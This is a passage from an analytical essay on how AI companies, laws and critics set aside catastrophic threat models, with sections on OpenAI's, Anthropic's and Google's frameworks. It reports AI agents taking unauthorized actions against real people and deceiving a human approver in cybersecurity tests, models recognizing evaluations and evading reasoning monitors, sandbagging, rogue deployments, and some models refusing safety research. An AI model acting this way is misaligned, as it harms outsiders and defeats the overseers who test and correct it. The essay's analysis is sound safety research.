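Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, disputes the danger itself. He argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at finding food, but think that freedom from predators might make up for it. Nobody has the data to say which effect would be larger. Other critics point out that some sugars occur in both mirror-image forms, even on ordinary germs, and that the immune system recognizes both. This is evidence against a mirror organism being completely invisible to the immune system, but the response might still be too weak.

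Esvelt says that no one has seriously challenged the hypothesis. That doesn't prove it, because an argument about an organism that doesn't exist is hard to refute. The interests of the people who made the argument matter more. The physicists who reviewed the colliders wanted the machines to run, whereas Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant to explore mirror life, were arguing against their own projects. There was also some incentive to find a danger. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looks for catastrophic risks, paid for Esvelt's research. Now called Coefficient Giving, it helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that leads the discussion.

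### Testing the parts

Researchers can still learn about the hazard in stages if they don't make anything alive. A mirror protein can't reproduce, so an experiment with one is survivable, and it could show how immune cells respond. Participants at a September 2025 workshop, which the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes, suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or in lab-grown tissue. The stronger the immune response, the weaker the case for alarm, but no result would settle how a whole, growing bacterium would fare.

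James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, asked the workshop for clear technical milestones at which everyone would stop and review the evidence. The most disputed candidate is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins. Adamala would stop before building one, because she thinks getting from there to mirror life would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop one to make drugs, and sees a large gap between that and a living thing. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but told the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

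*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could lower the cost and let more people attempt it. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large funder of science, has said it won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. The US policy of July 2026 that restricts gain-of-function research also bars federal money for mirror life. But 虎嗅网 reported in September that no government had passed a law against it, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that work on detecting mirror organisms had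 begun. Detection might give some warning of a release, but there would still be no way to reverse it.

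## How AI developers, governments and critics set threat models aside

Companies that develop advanced AI intend to continue their work, unlike the biologists who warned about mirror life and were ready to give up the last step of their own research. The companies therefore have to decide which dangers to test for as they go. Several have published safety frameworks that list the risks they monitor, the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. Dangers left off the list get less attention, even if no one has explained why they were left off.

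### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is unusually explicit about how it chooses which risks to track. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a risk as a "Tracked Category" only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI tests its major new models for each tracked risk and must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that crosses a threshold. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Some risks that don't meet the criteria become "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without the same routine testing.

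OpenAI's framework counts a risk as plausible only if there is an identifiable causal path from the AI system to the harm. OpenAI accepts that some harms may call for safeguards even though they have never happened. The criterion excludes a general fear that a very capable system will somehow do something terrible, as well as dangers whose mechanism nobody has thought of. The first version, published in December 2023, promised a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", while the 2025 version relies on periodic reviews. Germany's Constitutional Court set a similar test when it asked the plaintiff in the CERN case to explain how the collider would cause a disaster.

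A risk is measurable if someone can build tests of ability that closely track the potential for harm. This criterion largely determines how risks are classified. OpenAI moved two dangers into the Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction. The other is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons. It said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, yet its own analysis suggested that nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave a similar reason for not studying a terrorist attack at Diablo Canyon.

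The tests are reliable only if a model does its best. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, as another Research Category. If a model can sandbag, even the tracked risks become harder to measure, and OpenAI suggests using a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It cited this definition when it stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe, which had been in its framework since 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described the change as a decision that mass manipulation was no longer a critical risk. OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. A manipulated election could do enormous damage, but it would be hard to attribute a specific number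 of deaths to it. OpenAI still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations. The severity criterion works like an acceptable-risk threshold, except that it applies to the size of the harm and not to its probability.

A risk is net new if the outcome was out of reach without advanced AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. This excludes harms that people could already cause just as easily. It is less restrictive than it sounds, because an old kind of attack still counts if AI makes it cheaper, larger or available to less skilled people. The fixed date also matters. Suppose that each new model makes some attack 20 percent easier than the last one did. Next to its predecessor, no model looks alarming, but after ten models the attack is

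1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 times as easy.

Measuring against a 2021 baseline captures the whole increase in risk since then. But the framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Virologists who defended experiments on bird flu made a similar comparison when they argued that nature might produce the same strains anyway.

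Finally, the harm must be felt at once or be impossible to repair. This excludes gradual harms that society could correct, such as job losses spread over many years. A slow harm still qualifies if it can't be repaired, but someone has to predict that in advance. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI might be impossible to remedy. Like the containment argument, this criterion relies on people being able to stop the excluded harms after they have begun.

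Because a risk has to meet all five criteria, each criterion adds another chance of rejecting a real danger by mistake. If, for illustration, each one wrongly excluded one real danger in ten and these errors were independent, a real danger would have a 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, chance of passing all five. The remaining 41 percent would be false negatives. OpenAI can correct some of these errors by later promoting risks from its Research Categories.

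Setting threat models aside matters most when the threat is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers never intended. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI lists a wider requirement for these safeguards, covering any model with dangerous abilities in a tracked category, only as a potential response to long-range autonomy.

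The framework is changing. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. According to the safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI was still using the same three categories in November.

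### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not publish a comparable checklist. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from abilities that would call for stronger protection. These include helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make new ones. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and trust to plausibly commit sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

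The policy's sabotage threshold directly addresses misalignment, and a plausible danger is enough to trigger it. Anthropic adds that the case for safety may at first rely heavily on the inability argument, which is based on what the models cannot do.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could automate or greatly accelerate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, the company tests for this only in AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess than the others.

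Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do about the risks it recognizes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Like the argument about wild viruses, this one compares the risk with a danger that would exist anyway, in this case from competitors.

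The policy requires regular reports on the overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case about sabotage into eight claims, much as NASA's engineers planned to do for the Mars samples. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another is that the threat modeling is sufficient, so the company has to defend its choice of scenarios as well as its estimates of them. The report's limitations section includes the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

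Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies levels of ability at which a model could create severe risks without further protection. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, wrote that it addresses risks in proportion to their severity and reserves the most rigorous treatment for critical threats. It added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. Both companies were looking for severe risks from the same kind of technology, so the difference came from how they defined and sorted those risks.

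The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version of the framework an improvement, especially its new kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels". It also notes that Google combined misalignment and the automation of AI research into one category, and that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

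### What the laws cover

Governments have also drawn up lists of risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how they can comply. The code is voluntary, as the Georgetown University research center CSET explains. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

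The code treats missing data differently from OpenAI's framework. It calls for precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, so difficulty in measuring a risk does not justify leaving it out. Companies will often have to assess and reduce risks with methods that are at least state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule a risk out by simpler means.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder,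 assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up through many small events, such as a million separate frauds. The law also excludes harm from information a model provides if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere, which is a legal version of "net new".

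New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Document | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
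| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure; the examples are existential threats and the destabilization of global systems |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU code of practice | No figure |

The companies mostly set limits on what a model can do, and the American laws set limits on how much harm could follow. None of these documents sets a maximum probability like the one-in-a-million rule for Mars samples. This avoids inventing a probability, but it leaves each company to judge how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place.

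The laws have made OpenAI address some of the risks it had set aside. To comply with California's act and the European code, the company published a second document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses the limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and it covers manipulation, loss of control and nuclear weapons. OpenAI can therefore be required by law to address a risk that doesn't meet its own criteria.

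OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. It also calls its three danger levels for loss of control exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. At the highest level, a model would outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring could not reliably detect whether it was evading control.

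OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when test results could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It is less cautious when deciding which categories of risk to track, because the Preparedness Framework requires a category to meet every criterion first.

### The argument from present harms

Some critics think the risk of human extinction from AI deserves little weight in public debate. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Weeks later, in June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

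When the editorial was published, AI systems were already spreading disinformation and making biased decisions, and police had arrested innocent people because of faulty facial recognition. These harms have identifiable victims, and lawmakers know roughly how to reduce them. According to the editorial, talk of doomsday draws attention away from them and helps AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, lets executives present themselves as the experts who should shape the rules, and encourages governments to race for the technology. If so, discussing extinction does damage now, even if AI could eventually cause it.

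The complaint about lost attention resembles the usual defense of an acceptable-risk threshold.

Under Price's rule, the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can ignore it. The editorial's argument that present harms deserve more attention does not show that extinction is unlikely enough to ignore. The editorial also has to claim that the two compete for attention, which researchers can test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

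The experiments measured readers' concern, which is less limited than a legislature's time. But lawmakers can sometimes address both present harms and speculative catastrophes. The EU's AI Act restricts facial recognition, regulates hiring software and requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control. The editorial's complaint about who gets to speak is harder to answer, because companies do influence the rules for their own products. That is a reason to seek advice from people outside those companies, some of whom also worry about extinction.

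### The argument from unreliable probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people do, especially if the restriction burdens some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. In their view, a forecaster's probability estimate is such a reason only if it rests on a sound method, and they consider three possible methods.

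One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support such an estimate. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology and not the future systems that people fear.

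Another method is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should occur. For AI, the unknowns include technical progress and government policy, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor examined through a months-long forecasting tournament from 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38 percent. The high end of the experts' estimates, 12 percent, was at least 100 times the low end of the forecasters'. Few participants changed their minds, and the reasons they wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

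A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could still have an excellent record, so a good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 percent confidence which one is better. The number is so large partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still more than any person makes.

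They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that it is rational for forecasters to choose the high end of their range, because scoring rules severely penalize giving a very low probability to something that then happens. This last argument is weaker, because a forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent gets the best expected score by answering the average, 0.505 percent, which is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

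The conclusion closely resembles the one courts reached when they called a feared disaster too speculative to consider.

Price's reply would be that uncertainty is no help to someone who wants to dismiss the danger. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can show that it is below the tiny value at which extinction becomes ignorable. The lower median from the tournament implies about

0.0038 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 30 million expected deaths,

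so it would have to be far too high before the stakes stopped mattering. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that multiplying a guess by 8 billion only produces a larger guess. Both points seem right. The estimates can't justify a particular policy by themselves, but their unreliability doesn't justify treating the risk as zero either.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor government policies on AI risk that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The remaining dispute is over burdensome measures, such as restrictions on open models, which make sense only if the risk is substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor would require better evidence before imposing these measures, while someone who follows Price would ask for evidence of safety before ruling them out.

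Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, and recommends that policymakers supplement experts' best-guess probabilities with other ways of expressing uncertainty.

### The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader case in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate the invention of an AI method from the later steps, in which companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organizations change how they work. These later steps have usually taken decades. Factories gained little from electricity at first because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers around it. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new software especially slowly, and regulation often requires them to.

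Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's ability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. They expect a system that misunderstands instructions or deceives its users to fail in minor jobs long before anyone gives it an important one. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid unreliable systems and that governments would have time to respond. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. They prefer measures that help society withstand many kinds of failure to measures that keep AI in a few hands.

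The argument has the form of the containment argument, with institutions and habits as the barriers in place of filters and sealed rooms.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is most convincing about harms that require AI to be in charge of much of the economy. Some of the threats in the companies' frameworks require very little diffusion. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model, whether or not hospitals and banks have adopted AI. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to appear first inside the major AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge their safety. These companies can adopt their own products quickly, and if the models speed up further research, AI abilities could grow faster than outside institutions adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people decide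 how much access a model gets even inside AI companies, and that a terrorist still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides accepted that alignment was an unsolved problem and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. This narrows the slow-diffusion argument but does not withdraw it, because Narayanan and Kapoor still expected AI to spread gradually until such a system arrived.

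## Which of these arguments carry over to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow-moving institutions to keep AI in check, while AI companies rely largely on what their models cannot yet do. Physicists had two better arguments for the safety of colliders, but these largely don't carry over to AI. Known theory ruled out the disaster, and similar collisions had already occurred in nature without causing it.

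### No forbidding theory and no cosmic rays

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could compare energy gains with losses in burning air, but nobody knows what the corresponding quantities would be for an AI system. AI Impacts points out that the theory of intelligence lacks foundations like those of nuclear physics, and that data are scarce because no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. An AI system could do great harm without solving any of the problems that mathematicians have proved no computer can solve. It would only have to outdo people at things like planning, programming and persuasion, and no known law limits machines to human ability at these tasks.

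Physics rules out parts of some AI scenarios. A large model needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so a runaway copy could hide only where both are available, though this limit weakens as models need less of each.

The best candidate for a natural precedent is how human institutions control capable people. Companies employ experts who know far more than their managers, and armies usually obey governments that could not defeat them. Audits, courts and rules that require two signatures keep most people honest enough. If societies have controlled capable people for centuries, perhaps they can control AI too.

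Armies sometimes stage coups, and clerks sometimes embezzle. Societies have survived such failures partly because one person can do only so much in a day and usually fears prison. The cosmic-ray argument depends on natural collisions being at least as dangerous as the collider's. Human employees don't meet that condition, because they are less dangerous than an AI system that works faster than anyone can follow and runs in thousands of copies.

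A rule requiring two signatures also depends on two employees rarely attempting the same fraud. But two copies of a model have the same training and probably the same flaws. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes one agent that left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task. Later agents found and used what it left behind. Institutions are a fair precedent for a system about as capable as a person, whose work people can check at their own pace, but a poor one for anything much more capable.

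AI also has its own track record. In its March review of Anthropic's case for the Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. This is a natural-exposure argument with an enormous number of exposures, but it covers only that model and the kinds of work people gave it. It doesn't cover a more capable successor, just as the cosmic rays on record don't cover a collider that exceeds their energy. Anthropic (2025) left most of the evidence from public use out of its pilot risk report on Opus 4 because it wanted an argument that could also apply to later models.

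### Thresholds and containment

AI Impacts found few attempts to set a maximum acceptable risk of extinction from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 percent, if the reward were the answers to humanity's greatest questions. With 8 billion people alive, a 2 percent risk means 160 million expected deaths, and it is nearly 7,000 times Compton's three in a million. This was one person's remark, and no company could show that it met such a limit without an agreed way to calculate the risk. Thresholds are more useful for things people can count, such as how often a filter lets a dangerous answer through.

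Containment for AI consists of isolated computers, software that monitors what a model does, and people who approve its actions. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models got into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions in each test, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, and the fourth after discovering that the search had missed some records. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

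A capable model can look for gaps in a barrier, whereas a microbe can get through one only by chance. How well the barrier holds therefore depends on how capable the model is, so the containment argument relies partly on the inability argument.

### The inability argument

The inability argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires certain skills.
2. Tests would reveal those skills if the model had them.
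3. The tests have not revealed them.
4. The model will not gain them while people are relying on the dismissal.

The argument that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe has the advantage that nobody has to know the model's goals. If the model can't carry out a plan to sabotage its developer, it is safe in that respect whether or not its training went wrong. The argument resembles the claim that a collider lacks the energy to make a black hole. But engineers choose a collider's energy before they switch it on, while developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

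In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave several reasons for reassurance: its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from most of the rest.

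METR published its assessment of that case on October 20 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

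The conclusion may well be right, but according to METR, the reasoning might not have revealed a real danger. It rests mostly on one of the several layers Anthropic had offered. METR's review was also fairly limited. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The second premise, that tests would reveal dangerous skills, is getting harder to defend. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to show how capable they are. METR has the same trouble with its own measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that abilities relevant to AI research are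 also becoming harder to measure.

OpenAI can no longer use the inability argument for cybersecurity. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. As CERN did with black holes, it replaced an argument that no longer held and continued its work. OpenAI now relies on containment, which requires different evidence from a low test score.

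### Why the dismissal needs an expiry date

A finding that a model lacks some skill can become obsolete when the next model is released, unlike a proof that air cannot burn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a November assessment by METR, which found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

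Suppose that a model is one year of progress, at the old pace, away from a dangerous skill. At the new pace, the margin lasts

12 / 1.9 ≈ 6 months,

or between four and eight months across the confidence interval. METR's October review appeared about three months after the July date that it covered, so half of such a margin would have gone before anyone could read it. This is only a rough guide, because the index measures performance on well-specified tasks and not the ability to do harm. Anthropic also lists the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its case, and a sudden change would make any calendar date too late. Outsiders can't check the pace for themselves, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

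AISI allowed the agents in its cybersecurity tests to use the internet because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models. That judgment had no expiry date, and AISI says it did not revisit the judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

A better approach is to state in advance what the dismissal covers. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report set conditions that a later model would have to meet for the same conclusion to apply. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The dismissal should also stop applying if people start using the same model differently. In another document, Anthropic judged that the harm it feared would become highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, much as senior employees do. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so a review at each public release can come too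 late. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising.

### Tests that a model may recognize

Developers can also test a model in stages, starting in a simulated network or on unimportant work and widening its access if nothing goes wrong. The biologists who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA did something similar. But unlike the mice in their experiments, a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave given the chance than to test what it can do.

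Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 1 percent of tests, and a developer who ran 100 tests would have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If the model never recognized a test, that chance would be about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). If it recognized every test, the developer would see nothing wrong no matter how many tests were run.

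The system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reason to worry about this. In passages Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A good score from such a model is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that recognizes fewer tests.

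Good scores can also reflect real improvement. OpenAI built a new test after one of its systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in the test does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the result alongside the findings on how often the model recognizes tests.

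The AISI incident, also in July, shows a different way recognition can mislead. AISI ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

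The conditions were unusual in that AISI had switched on internet access, switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. No agent tried to break out of the isolated computers, though AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

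AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was in a test, that belief made its behavior worse, so a test could exaggerate the danger as well as hide it. To investigate this, AISI replayed the scenario in a follow-up study in October and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were in a test.

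In July, Anthropic attributed the other incidents to models that believed they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers replayed the most serious incident, Mythos 5 stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of that incident that Anthropic has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means.

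Staged testing is still worth doing because a failure is informative even if a success is not. But a run of successes should lead to wider access only when people also monitor the model's behavior in real work and can withdraw that access.

### AI help in making a pandemic pathogen

In this threat model, someone who intends harm uses an AI system to make and release a pathogen that spreads widely. It is the least speculative of the three, since pandemics happen without any new science, but how much the AI system would help them is uncertain.

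Would-be attackers have had textbooks and search engines for decades, and no known attack has started a pandemic, which is some evidence that information alone isn't enough to start one. But an AI model might help someone work out why an experiment failed, which a textbook can't do. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps in an attack could also understate the risk, because one capable model could make several steps easier at once.

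The inability argument seems to matter less for AI than it did. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, that had gone unnoticed for 11 months. The earlier rating must therefore have depended partly on the filters, so the dismissal relied on containment. For models that anyone can download, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this works well for protein models, but that further training might undo it.

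Staged tests are more informative here because researchers can run them on people, giving novices harmless laboratory tasks and comparing those who use a model with those who use a search engine. The case for strict safeguards would be stronger if the model made a large difference and weaker if it made none. It would also be stronger if a downloadable model matched the restricted ones, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

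A false positive would mostly burden biologists and students whose legitimate questions the filters block, and it could slow some vaccine research. Companies can reduce these harms by giving verified researchers wider access, and they can loosen a filter in a day. Because millions of people could die, this threat model is one of those to act on now.

### A model that undermines its developer's safety work

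AI companies increasingly use their own models for research. A model that quietly did safety research badly, or skewed its results, could make later models look safer than they are.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instances, though some models frequently refused to do the work. This is reassuring, though as usual the models may have recognized the tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission.

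The argument that AI models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe covers only part of the threat of sabotage. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report found strong reasons to doubt that a model could cause harms that require long, highly reliable work without being detected. But a model needs much less skill to do many small tasks slightly worse than it could. Anthropic now treats this "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate danger and thinks the risk of catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated.

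Human institutions are a useful precedent here, because companies already know how to look for dishonest employees. If a model spoiled 5 percent of its experiments and staff independently repeated 60 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent,

assuming that a repeat reveals the problem. A model that spoiled only a few crucial experiments would probably escape a random check, so staff should also repeat the results on which a release depends. The checkers need to be independent of the model. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which may catch honest mistakes but can't be independent evidence about this particular danger.

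Much stronger measures would be called for if sabotage were confirmed, if monitors missed planted examples of it, or if models were increasingly allowed to work like senior employees with little supervision. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points to one warning sign in the August report, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents having access to sensitive resources.

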